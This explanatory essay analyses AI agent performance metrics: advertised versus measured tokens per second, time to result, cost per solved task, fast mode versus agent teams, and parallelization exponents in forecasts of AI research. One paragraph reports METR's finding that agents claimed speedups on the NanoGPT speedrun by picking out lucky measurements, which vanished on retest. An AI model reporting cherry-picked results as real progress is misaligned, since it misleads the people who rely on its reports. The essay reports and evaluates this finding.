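*tok/s Is the Most Deceptive Performance Metric in Agentic Scenarios* describes how a programmer compared the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a home workstation and on the cloud service Cerebras. Cerebras advertised about 1,500 tokens per second, nearly 15 times the 102 that the programmer measured at home. But the advertised figure was for short prompts and excluded the time taken to read them, while the home figure came from long coding sessions and included that time.

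With the programmer's usual long prompts, Cerebras generated 1,040 tokens per second, 6.6 times the workstation's 157. When the time to read the prompt was included, Cerebras was 3.5 times as fast. The wait before the first token took up 55% of the time for a typical Cerebras response. The Cerebras figures are rough because they come from only 28 responses.

Even the ratio of 3.5 leaves out tools. If the model took 41% of the time on the slower system, as in the TraceLab sessions, making it 3.5 times as fast would give an overall speedup of

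1 / (0.59 + 0.41/3.5) ≈ 1.4

The fast session also ended early. Every request repeats the agent's history, so a faster agent sends more tokens per minute. This one sent about 865,000 tokens in about 65 seconds, nearly twice the service's per-minute limit, and the service refused further requests. The programmer stopped after a little over three minutes, having spent $1.57. Because the task was unfinished, the run had no time to result, despite its excellent throughput per user. A higher limit would have avoided this.

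OpenAI had a similar problem on its own servers. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) explains that the company's earlier models wrote about 65 tokens per second, slowly enough to hide the time its servers spent checking and preparing each request. That work became the bottleneck for a coding model that could write nearly 1,000 tokens per second. OpenAI kept a connection open between requests and stopped reprocessing the full history, which made agent loops up to 40% faster. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports that the changes cut the overhead of each round trip by 80%.

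The effect is large because agents write little in each step. The median step in the TraceLab sessions had 214 output tokens, which take 3.3 seconds at 65 tokens per second and 0.2 seconds at 1,000. If each step also has one second of overhead, the faster model finishes a step 3.5 times as fast as the slower one, rather than 15 times as fast. Cutting the overhead by 80% reduces the faster model's step from 1.2 seconds to 0.4, with no change in throughput per user.

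### Four other measures

Total throughput, critical-path length, time to result and cost per solved task each describe something that throughput per user misses. Each can also mislead.

| Measure | What it captures | How to make it look better | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total throughput | how much text the whole team writes | add agents, messages or repeated work | token counts for every agent, start and end times |
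| Critical-path length | how well the team divides the work | put more work into each step, or leave out waits | a record of which step waited for which, and how long each took |
| Time to result | the whole wait, including tools and repairs | lower the standard for acceptance, leave out failed runs, or spend far more computation | time stamps, a fixed test of the result, a record of human help |
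| Cost per solved task | spending, including waste and failures | choose easy tasks, or leave out failed runs, tools and human labor | the full bill for every attempt, and the number of accepted results |

Total throughput is the easiest measure to calculate and is useful for deciding how many chips a team needs. It is a poor measure of progress unless the number of tokens needed for the task stays roughly constant, which it didn't in the two Fermat runs.

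The critical path explains why a team is slow, but it is harder to measure. AgentX had to infer from time stamps which requests had waited for which subagents. A complete record would also include the work people do. Liang (2026) models the part of a task that needs human judgment as a serial part, as in Amdahl's law. If a person has to do a fifth of the work, agents can't make the whole task more than five times as fast. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

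Time to result is the measure closest to what the user cares about, provided the test for accepting a result is good. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a public challenge called the NanoGPT speedrun. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their final versions were no faster than the starting point when METR retested them, because the agents had only picked out lucky measurements. Even for the best models, METR thinks the challenge's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the improvements. If ten improvements cost $1,000 and a maintainer accepts seven, each accepted improvement costs about $143 instead of $100.

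Cost per solved task needs to include more kinds of spending than most reports count. In the TraceLab sessions, output accounted for only 11.2% of the estimated token cost, while rereading cached history accounted for 59.5%. In METR's runs, experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most attempts, so counting only tokens would have missed most of the spending.

For tasks with no clear point at which they are solved, METR plots improvement against total spending and finds the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. On the speedrun, a 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor, and the agents' horizons were between $0 and $3,000. Agents were better value than humans only on small budgets. The estimate of human cost is uncertain, but the method has the advantage of counting the cost of agents' experiments as well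 as their tokens.

Time and cost are most informative together, because a team can usually finish sooner by using more computation, and a single cheap agent can keep the cost per solved task low but take weeks.

### One fast agent or a team of four

Current prices make it easy to compare paying for a faster stream with paying for more streams. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fast mode costs twice as much, at $16 and $80, and is up to 2.5 times as fast.

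Consider again a task of 1,000,000 output tokens, with a standard stream of 50 tokens per second. In fast mode, a single agent writes 125 per second. The alternative is a team of four at standard speed, in which each agent writes an extra 8,000 tokens of messages and repeated work, following the earlier assumption of 2,000 per team member. If tools take no time and 80% of the task is divisible, the team needs

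4,000 + 4,000 + 160 = 8,160 seconds

for the serial part, the divided part and the overhead. If only 40% is divisible, it needs 12,000 + 2,000 + 160 = 14,160 seconds.

The last column of the table assumes instead that the single agent at standard speed spends 60% of its time on tools, about as much as in the TraceLab sessions. Fast mode doesn't speed up the tools, but four agents can run four tools at once.

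| Set-up | Output cost | Time without tools | Time with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, standard | $40.00 | 20,000 s | 50,000 s |
| One agent, fast mode | $80.00 | 8,000 s | 38,000 s |
| Team of four, 80% divisible | $41.28 | 8,160 s | 20,160 s |
| Team of four, 40% divisible | $41.28 | 14,160 s | 35,160 s |

Without tools, the team and the fast agent finish at nearly the same time when 80% of the task is divisible, and the team costs about half as much. When 40% is divisible, the fast agent finishes an hour and 43 minutes sooner but costs $38.72 more, so the fast agent is worth buying if an hour of waiting costs the user more than about $23. With tools, the team finishes sooner in both cases.

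The break-even share follows from setting the two times equal. If g is the share of a standard agent's time spent writing and c is the team's overhead as a fraction of that agent's total time, then for four agents and a 2.5-fold fast mode

break-even divisible share = (0.6·g + c) / 0.75

This is 81% without tools (g = 1, c = 0.008) and 32% with them (g = 0.4, c = 0.0032). These numbers favor the team because its overhead is small and its tools don't slow each other down, unlike those of Cursor's agents when they all compiled at once. Without tools, the team can't beat the fast agent on any task once c exceeds 0.15, or 150,000 extra tokens per agent. The numbers also favor the fast agent, because 2.5 is the most that fast mode offers and an agent that hits its rate limit falls back to standard speed.

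Fast mode doubles the price of tokens, so the team is cheaper than a single fast agent if it uses less than twice as many. In February 2026, fast mode for Opus 4.6 cost six times the standard price, according to The Decoder, so the limit was six times as many tokens. Anthropic's research teams used 3.75 times as many tokens as single agents on average, which would have made the team cheaper then but would make the fast agent cheaper now.

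Counting the tokens that agents read makes the bill much larger but doesn't change that rule much. For every output token, the TraceLab agents read about 281 tokens from the cache and 12.5 new ones. At that ratio and Fable 5.2's prices, including $0.20 per million for cached tokens, the standard agent's bill would be about $196 instead of $40. If cached tokens also cost twice as much in fast mode, and the team reads in proportion to what it writes, the fast agent is worth its price in the 40% case only if an hour of waiting costs more than about $110.

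A mixed arrangement, in which one agent in fast mode does the serial part and hands the rest to four agents at standard speed, does better than either. With 40% of the work divisible and no tools, it takes 4,800 + 2,000 + 160 = 6,960 seconds and costs $65.28 in output, which is both faster and cheaper than the single fast agent. Each agent should stay at one speed throughout, because fast mode and standard speed have separate caches, and switching means paying for the agent to reread part or all of its history.

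### Parallel copies in forecasts of AI research

Forecasters face the same choice on a larger scale when they estimate how quickly AI could speed up AI research. More computing power could run more copies of an AI researcher or, up to a point, run each copy faster. Many forecasts discount extra copies with an exponent, usually called λ, so that N copies working in parallel count as one copy working

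N^λ times as fast

If λ were 1, adding copies would help as much as an equal increase in speed, and if λ were 0, extra copies would add nothing. The last column shows how many standard copies would match one copy in fast mode, which runs 2.5 times as fast.

| λ | 1,000 copies count as one running | Copies needed to match a 2.5-fold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 times as fast | about 98 |
| 0.4 | 16 times as fast | about 10 |
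| 0.5 | 32 times as fast | about 6 |
| 0.7 | 126 times as fast | about 4 |

The AI Futures Model, a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, uses an exponent of about 0.5 for coding work, and other forecasters have argued for values such as 0.4 and 0.55. In economics, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many estimates of how much new knowledge extra research spending or staff produces, and found a lower average exponent of about 0.2. It also found some evidence of publication bias, and higher values in studies that measured research by labor.

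Such estimates may be too pessimistic for AI. When a human research field grows, wages rise and its researchers' average quality can fall, while every new copy of a model is as good as the last. But copies also think alike. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

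A single exponent is also unlikely to fit teams of every size. With λ = 0.4, growing from 100 researchers to 1,000 is equivalent to making the first 100 work 2.5 times as fast, which seems reasonable. But it also makes 1,000 researchers equivalent to one working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about AI companies of different sizes, in effect assumes an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 staff and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. The fivefold and fiftyfold increases therefore each count as roughly a threefold speedup.

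Trammell goes further and objects to any fixed exponent above zero, because it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, build and test improvements in turn. He argues that today's tools limit how much research can usefully happen at once. Better tools, including agent teams, can raise that limit, and whether AI research keeps accelerating depends partly on how fast they raise it.

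The worked example has such a ceiling. With tools left out, the speedup of its team of four corresponds to λ ≈ 0.65 when 80% of the task is divisible and λ ≈ 0.25 when 40% is. But in the 80% case, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to five for any number of agents, while even λ = 0.5 predicts a speedup of five with 25 agents and ten with 100.

Running one copy faster also has a limit, because a researcher who thinks a hundred times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. Agents that spend 70% of their time running code could become at most 1.4 times as fast by writing faster. Forecasts that use speed as the standard and don't discount it need a separate term for this limit, and the AI Futures Model includes one for experiment computing power.

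Trammell proposes measuring the limits of adding agents directly, by giving ever larger groups the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. Researchers could see at what group size agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools let groups grow larger before that happens. Adding runs with fewer but faster agents would show how many extra agents are needed to match a given increase in speed.
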